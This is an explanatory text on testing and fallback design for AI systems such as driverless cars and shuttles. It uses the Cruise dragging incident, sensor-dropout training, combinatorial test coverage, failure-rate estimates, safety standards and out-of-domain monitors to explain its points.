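1. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car.
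2. The Cruise car braked, but it struck her, ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software wrongly classified the event as a collision with the side of the car. For that kind of collision, its fallback was to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car drove forward about 20 feet, or 6 metres, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.
5. One rear wheel was spinning against her leg at a different speed from the others. The software interpreted this as a faulty wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car.

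She survived with serious injuries. A camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software detected her legs only briefly, and it did not recognize them as part of a person or keep track of her. As with Uber's car in Tempe, the sensors had picked up evidence that the software failed to use. The car finally stopped because of a second mistake, when the software treated a correct reading as a sign of a broken sensor.

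Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again. A calculation like Chow's shows when the car should stay where it is instead. Suppose staying in the lane has an expected loss of 1, and dragging a person has a loss of 1,000. If *p* is the probability that someone is under the car, pulling over has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so the car should move only if *p* is below 1 in 1,000. After a collision with a pedestrian who has disappeared from view, *p* is far higher than that. Cruise's software did not make this comparison, because once it had classified the event as a side collision, it no longer included a person under the car among the possibilities.

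The example also shows that no single fallback suits every situation. Cruise's car should have stayed still, whereas a car blocking an ambulance should move. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, has argued for four years that SAE's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and he writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the blackout shows why. He would classify a car as level 4, meaning that it needs no human ready to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help. Stopping in the middle of an intersection does not necessarily reduce the risk to the people around the car.

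Like pulling over, remote help depends on conditions that may not be met. It needs a working connection, an available worker, and enough of a view of the scene for that worker to judge it. A company can set a time limit after which the car stops waiting and does something else, such as moving to the nearest kerb. The company must then decide how long the limit should be and what the car should do if it cannot find a free space.

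### Driving without a camera or lidar

A car that loses one sensor may not need to stop if its software can work with the rest. That ability depends heavily on how the software was trained. A model that has always received both camera images and lidar measurements may learn to combine them in a way that fails when either is blank. Similarly, the model that had always received both blood test results gave poor predictions when one was replaced by a zero.

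Developers can prepare a model for this by removing inputs at random during training, a method called modality dropout. Suppose a car has six cameras and one lidar, and the training program blanks each of the seven with a probability of 10 percent. The model then sees:

| Sensors missing | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| One particular sensor and no other | 5.3% |
| Two particular sensors and no other | 0.6% |

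The model trains on many examples of each single loss but few of any particular pair. Raising the removal probability to 30 percent would add examples of pairs, but all seven sensors, the car's normal state, would then be present in only 8 percent of the examples. Random removal also makes each loss independent of the others, so a fault such as a broken cable that blanks three cameras at once would be rare in training, even if it were the most likely fault on the road.

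In *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a simpler version in which training switches between cameras and lidar together, cameras alone, and lidar alone. They tested how well their model detected objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the lidar was missing, the model scored 35.5 points higher than BEVFusion, an earlier system that combines the same sensors. This gain cannot be credited to the training method alone, because MetaBEV also combines the sensors differently. When the cameras were missing, it still scored 69.2, higher than some earlier systems scored with both sensors. For this kind of task, then, losing the lidar is much more serious than losing the cameras, probably because cameras do not measure distance directly.

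Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) averaged each system's results with both sensors, with cameras alone and with lidar alone. On a measure of detection accuracy scored out of 100, their system, *UniBEV*, averaged 52.5, MetaBEV 48.7 and BEVFusion 43.5. The average gives the loss of lidar as much weight as normal operation with both sensors. A company choosing a system would weight the three cases by how often they occur and how much harm a missed object would do in each.

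A more recent design is meant to make the model less dependent on having every sensor. *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with three separate decoders, the parts that turn sensor data into detected objects. One uses camera data, one uses lidar data and one uses both. For each possible object, another part of the model chooses a decoder according to the quality of the data. If something blocks one camera, the model can rely on lidar in that direction and on both sensors elsewhere. The paper reports better results than existing models under several simulated failures, including lost cameras and a lidar with a reduced field of view. However, the model can choose the wrong decoder if it misjudges the quality of the data, which may happen when a camera keeps sending the same sharp image from ten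 seconds ago.

Robots that handle objects can be just as sensitive to changes in what their cameras show. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that control a robot arm from images and a written instruction. Small changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position, lowered the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent in some cases. The camera was still working, so a check for missing data would not have detected the problem.

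Changing the instruction, by contrast, had little effect, and further tests indicated that the models tended to ignore it. They could do this because the scene usually made the task clear. If removing an input does not reduce performance, the model may perform well without it or may never have used it. Only a test in which the same scene calls for different actions under different instructions can distinguish these two explanations.

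None of these experiments measures crashes. They score detections in recorded drives or success in simulated tasks, and a car's safety also depends on how it responds when it can detect less. It can slow down, for example. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs

*v* + *v*²/10

metres to stop. If it can reliably detect an obstacle 100 metres away, it can travel at up to 27 metres per second, or about 97 kilometres an hour. If the loss of its lidar halves that distance to 50 metres, the limit falls to 17.9 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour. The car can continue at the lower speed, provided that its software knows the lidar has failed and its engineers have measured how far it can see without it.

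## How engineers specify and test the range of inputs

A car can keep driving without its lidar only if its engineers expected the loss and tested for it. The same applies to every other condition a system may meet, but there are usually far too many conditions to test every combination. Engineers therefore list the conditions, choose a manageable set of tests, measure what those tests leave out, and watch for new conditions once the system is in use.

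### Writing down the domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. It resembles the schema of a data pipeline, but it also describes the world outside the software, such as the weather and the people nearby. The table shows a small invented domain for a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus.

| Parameter | Values in the domain | Meaning of "absent" |
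|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night | The light sensor sends nothing |
| Rain | none, light, heavy | The rain sensor sends nothing |
| Visibility | 50–100 m, 100–200 m, over 200 m | The software has no estimate |
| Road surface | dry, wet, covered in leaves | The software has no estimate |
| Traffic signal | red, amber, green | The signal is dark or hidden |
| Speed limit | 10, 20, 30 km/h | The map gives no limit |
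| People within 20 m | none, one, several | The detector returns no result |
| Position error | under 10 cm, 10–30 cm, 30 cm–1 m | The shuttle has no position |
| Passengers | none, seated, standing | The cabin camera is off |
| Delay to remote worker | under 0.2 s, 0.2–1 s, 1–3 s | There is no connection |

To fill in the last column, the engineers have to decide what the shuttle should do when each input is missing. The column also distinguishes "none", when the detector finds no people, from "absent", when the detector sends no data. If the people detector crashes and the software records zero people, the shuttle will drive as if the road were clear.

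The domain excludes ice and visibility below 50 metres, so the engineers also need tests just beyond those limits to check that the shuttle detects these conditions and stops.

Testing only a few values of a continuous quantity can miss a fault. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program whose faulty code runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. If a tester treats every pressure under 20 as low and always uses 15 to represent low pressure, the tests will never run the faulty code. Testers therefore usually add values on either side of each boundary they know about.

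### Choosing the tests

Each of the ten parameters can take one of three values or be absent, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Running them all at one simulated test a minute would take about two years.

Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of values for any *t* parameters appear in at least one test. With *n* parameters of *v* values each, the number of these combinations is

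C(*n*, *t*) × *v*^*t*

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters from *n*. The last column of the next table gives the number of tests that NIST's free software needs to cover them all.

| Combinations of | Calculation | Number | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters | 45 × 16 | 720 | 30 |
| 3 parameters | 120 × 64 | 7,680 | 151 |
| 4 parameters | 210 × 256 | 53,760 | 657 |

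So few tests are enough because each one sets all ten parameters and so covers 45 pairs of values at once. Any two parameters have 16 combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed. By 2010, mathematicians had proved that the minimum is at least 19 and had found a set of 24 that covers every pair.

A smaller example shows how such a set works. Suppose that three of the shuttle's inputs are each either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair:

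| Test | Signal | Position | Remote connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | present |
| 2 | present | absent | absent |
| 3 | absent | present | absent |
| 4 | absent | absent | present |

For any two columns, the four rows contain all four combinations. But no test removes all three inputs, although a power cut might. Inputs often disappear together because they share a cause, as in the San Francisco blackout, so engineers should add tests for the groups that a single fault could remove. They should also exclude impossible combinations, such as heavy rain on a dry road, which reduces the shuttle's pairs to 719.

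The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values among any *t* parameters grows roughly in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of parameters and *v* is the number of values each can take. Adding values therefore increases the number of tests much faster than adding parameters. Going from 10 parameters to 20 adds about 30 percent, while going from four values to eight roughly quadruples the number needed to cover pairs. NIST's software needs 117 tests to cover pairs for ten parameters of eight values each. A missing input may have to be tested as several values, because a sensor may send nothing, send an error code, or repeat an old reading, and the software may handle only one of these correctly.

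Each test also needs a correct result to compare with the system's behaviour. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the oracle problem and describe three ways to deal with it. The easiest is to check only for crashes and other obvious failures. The second is to build a model of the system that predicts the right result for each test. The third is to write rules that must always hold, such as "if the signal is absent, the shuttle stops before the line". In tests of smart cards, such rules detected 80 to 90 percent of the errors. They suit trained models well, because an engineer can often say what a shuttle must never do even when they can't say exactly how it should drive.

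### Measuring what the tests cover

Engineers can also measure the coverage of tests they already have, including recorded trips that nobody designed as tests. If the possible *t*-way combinations form the set *U*^t, and those that appear in the data form *D*^t, coverage is

|*D*^t| / |*U*^t|

where the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. If the shuttle's recorded trips contain 540 of the 720 pairs, their pair coverage is 75 percent. The other 180 are combinations for which, as *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* puts it, nobody has shown the system to be correct.

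The coverage of a set of tests can vary widely depending on how coverage is defined. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Four tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so coverage is 79 percent. A stricter definition counts only the pairs of inputs that have all four combinations tested. Two of the six pairs meet it, so coverage is 33 percent. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore state the definition used.

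The measure also applies to the agent benchmarks. AM-Bench made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing, and mainly changed one of the three at a time. If each is treated as an input with three values (clear, ambiguous or missing), there are 27 pairs of values to cover. If each of the benchmark's seven versions had changed at most one input, they would cover 15 pairs, or 56 percent, and would never test an agent with both the goal and the constraints missing. Nine versions could cover every pair. UnderSpecBench instead used all 32 combinations of its three factors for every task.

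### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering pairs is worthwhile only if most failures depend on one or two conditions. NIST began investigating this in 1999, using records of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. In the NASA software, a single value triggered 67 percent of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 percent, and combinations of up to three for 98 percent. NIST (2016) reported that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure that needed more than six parameters to trigger it.

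If the shuttle's faults followed the NASA pattern, the 30 tests would include the conditions that trigger about 93 percent of them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pair testing can miss 10 to 40 percent or more of faults, which is too many for critical software. They recommend covering combinations of four to six parameters when failure would be serious.

The evidence covers only failures that somebody noticed and explained. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough information to determine how many conditions the failure required. Testing all pairs could have detected 97 percent of those 109, and the most complex required four conditions. A failure that depends on six conditions is harder to reproduce than one that depends on two, so the other 233 recalls may well include more of the complex ones. The browser and the server were early releases, which probably contained more simple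 faults than mature software does. Kuhn also notes that researchers planted the errors in another study, of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### Whether learned models follow the same rule

Failures in ordinary software tend to depend on few conditions because of how programs branch. Combinations of values affect which path a program takes (NIST, 2019), but programmers write each branch by hand, and few branches test six conditions at once. A neural network combines all its inputs in weighted sums instead of using such branches, so an error may depend on small contributions from thousands of pixels.

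One successful test of a learned model under a combination of conditions, such as a wet road at night, is weak evidence that the model handles that combination. Two photographs of a wet road at night can differ in every pixel, and a network may classify one correctly and the other incorrectly. Engineers therefore need to test many different examples of each combination.

According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures result from a combination of only a few conditions. The paper adds that the method has been used in deep learning to get diverse tests and high coverage, but not to model how conditions interact to affect the model. No study described here has counted how many conditions must typically combine to make a learned model fail.

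Some evidence suggests that coverage is useful anyway. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports a correlation between coverage and error on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. These results suggest that gaps in coverage are worth filling, but they don't show that a model is safe if it passes tests of every pair. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than road scenes.

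Researchers have also tried measuring coverage inside the network. Under the strictest common coverage measure for ordinary software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration requires for the most critical aircraft software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) points out that this measure does not fit neural networks, where the inputs matter more than the code. A typical network performs the same sequence of calculations on every image, so a single test can run nearly all of its code.

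Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Suppose a network has four neurons, and one image activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4. These two tests reach 100 percent coverage, but an image that activates 1 and 3 together might still cause an error. In combinatorial testing terms, neuron coverage measures only one parameter at a time.

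Experiments have mostly gone against neuron coverage as a measure of test quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that increasing neuron coverage made test sets worse: they caught fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. Li and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that this kind of coverage does not correlate with a network's errors on natural images. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* presents its own correlation as evidence against that claim. But it measured combinations of values in the data, while Li and colleagues were criticizing measures of activity inside the network, so both may be right.

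### A missile seen from a new angle

Even a crude measure of coverage could have revealed a gap in a US Air Force experiment. In a December 2021 story on the military news site Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well when the sensor viewed the scene at an oblique angle and the task was to find one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave the program data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above, and the task was to find several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 percent.

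The 90 percent was therefore the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy. The figures come from a general's remarks, with no number of tests or published data, so they are more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement of it.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, propose a way to compare the data a model trained on with the data it will meet elsewhere. If *S* is the training data and *T* is the new data, the measure is the share of the combinations in *T* that never appear in *S*:

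|*T*^t \ *S*^t| / |*T*^t|

The backslash means "without", so the top line counts the combinations that are in *T* but not in *S*. Simpson's account gives two parameters, the angle and the number of missiles. Their values were "oblique" and "one" in the original data, and "near-vertical" and "several" in the new data. Neither new value was in the original data, so the measure is 100 percent even for single values. An engineer could have calculated this before running the program.

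The calculation would have worked only if someone had listed the sensor's angle as a parameter. It also can't show which change caused the failure, because the angle and the number of missiles changed together. Testing the other two combinations, one missile from above and several at an oblique angle, would have separated the effects of the two changes.

A gap in the training images may be harder to fill than to find. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from more angles, but the Air Force cannot easily collect pictures of another country's missiles. According to the same story, researchers increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones. These images can supply a missing angle, but the model may learn features that exist only in them.

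### Estimating what nobody has tested

Tests can also give an estimate of how often the system will fail in use. Suppose that it passes *N* tests without a failure, and that its true chance of failing in each case is *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*

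If the shuttle completes 3,000 trips without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. At 500 trips a day, a rate that high would still mean one failure every two days on average.

Rare and serious failures require a very large number of tests. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that a driverless car does no worse.

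The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, that engineers recognize every failure, and that the system stays the same. A software update breaks the last assumption, so strictly speaking, engineers should restart the count after each update.

The 30 tests that cover the shuttle's pairs don't meet these assumptions either. Each parameter is absent in about a quarter of them, far more often than in real use, so even if all 30 succeed, engineers can't conclude that the failure rate is below 3/30, or 10 percent. Random trips can miss rare combinations. If dark signals and lost connections each occur in one trip in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, they coincide in one in a million, and 3,000 random trips have only a 0.3 percent chance of including that pair. Engineers therefore need designed tests to find faults in rare combinations and random tests to estimate how often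 the system fails.

Another formula estimates how often the system will meet something new. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If engineers sort *N* cases into kinds, and *n*₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁/*N*

The most recent case shows why. It was new when it arrived if its kind appears only once in the records. If the order of the cases is arbitrary, any of the *N* cases could have come last, and *n*₁ of them are the only case of their kind.

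Suppose engineers review 10,000 shuttle trips and find 40 kinds of event that each happened only once, such as a loose horse or a fallen lamp post. The chance that the next trip includes a kind of event not seen before is about 40 divided by 10,000, or 0.4 percent. At 500 trips a day, that is about two trips a day. This estimate includes events nobody has imagined, which no coverage measure can account for.

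The formula assumes that future trips resemble past ones, so engineers cannot use it with data from summer driving to estimate the chance of a new event in the first snow. The result also depends on how finely they sort events. If they treat each of 10,000 trips as its own kind of event, every kind appears once, and the estimated chance that the next trip brings a new kind is 100 percent. The formula also doesn't show whether a new event would be harmless or fatal.

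### What standards and law require

Several standards now call for developers to do parts of this work. These standards are generally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Published in 2023 | A structured description of an automated vehicle's operational design domain, covering the road and its surroundings, environmental conditions, and moving things such as traffic |
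| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | A search for hazards that arise in a road vehicle even when nothing has broken |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Safety work on the AI parts of road vehicles, including their training and test data |
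| Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency | Second issue in March 2024 | A defined domain for each machine-learning component, with representative data and monitoring in use |

ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem of unlisted variables. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and by whether they are hazardous. Developers must make known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers hazards like the one in the Tempe crash, which happened even though the sensors worked.

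UL 4600 leaves the developer to choose the methods and argue that they are sufficient. This suits new technology, but the result depends on how critically someone examines the argument. None of the five documents sets a single figure for how much of a domain the tests must cover. The aviation guidance is not binding, although the agency proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these expectations into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and consider the place and setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires systems to have appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout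 their life, including resilience to errors and faults. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

What counts as "complete" depends on the intended purpose, so a developer who states a narrow purpose has less to cover. A stated purpose resembles an operational design domain and has the same weakness, which is that people may use the system outside it. Article 9 partly deals with this by requiring developers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse.

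These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own safety legislation, so Articles 10 and 15 do not apply to them directly.

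### When the list is incomplete

McCarthy's qualification problem also applies to operational design domains, since anyone can think of another condition that belongs in the domain's list of conditions. Engineers often reply that the list need not be complete, because a monitor can detect when the system has left its domain and a fallback can then bring the system to a safe state.

Monitoring works best for conditions on the list. The shuttle's software can compare its estimate of visibility with the 50-metre limit and stop if the estimate is lower. The monitor can also record combinations of conditions that never occurred in testing. If the shuttle encounters 600 pairs of conditions in its first month and 30 of them are new, engineers can add those 30 to the tests.

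An unlisted condition has no limit to check, so a monitor can instead compare the raw sensor data with the training data and raise an alarm if they look too different. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 trips involve an unlisted condition, and that the monitor detects 90 percent of these but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary trips. Over those 10,000 trips, it will raise nine real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be real. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms, as Meta's engineers did.

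The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a monitor. Under Chow's rule, a system that loses 0.20 by declining should answer when its confidence is above 80 percent. The Air Force program was 90 percent confident, so it would have kept answering, even though its actual expected loss was 0.75 per answer.

Some conditions also disable the monitor or give it nothing to detect. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, from the US research nonprofit MITRE, describes early smart thermostats that let houses get very cold when their batteries died. A fallback that ran on the same battery could not have helped. In another example, a woman put a cheap screen protector on her phone and found that anyone's fingerprint unlocked it. The phone presumably treated each print as an ordinary match, so nothing triggered a fallback to a password.

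The fallback must also be safe in the condition that triggered it. Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath it, and Waymo's cars waited for remote workers who had too many requests. If *q* is the chance of an unlisted condition, *m* the chance that the monitor misses it, and *f* the chance that the fallback is unsafe, then the chance of an unprotected case is

*q* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

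With *q* = 0.001, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, this is 0.000145, about a seventh of the risk without a monitor. If the fog that impairs the shuttle also keeps its monitor from detecting the problem, *m* might be 0.8. The result is then 0.00081, and the monitor and fallback together remove only about a fifth of the risk.

The reply therefore depends on *m* and *f*, which are hard to measure for conditions that nobody has listed. Engineers can leave a known condition, such as snow, out of the training data and test whether the monitor detects it. This test gives a useful estimate for conditions that differ from the training data about as much as snow does.

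They can also have people review a random sample of trips, including those without an alarm. If Good's formula suggests that 0.4 percent of trips involve something new, but the monitor flags only 0.1 percent, it is missing at least three-quarters of the new events. Some new events will be harmless, so the reviewers also have to judge which ones the shuttle should have stopped for.
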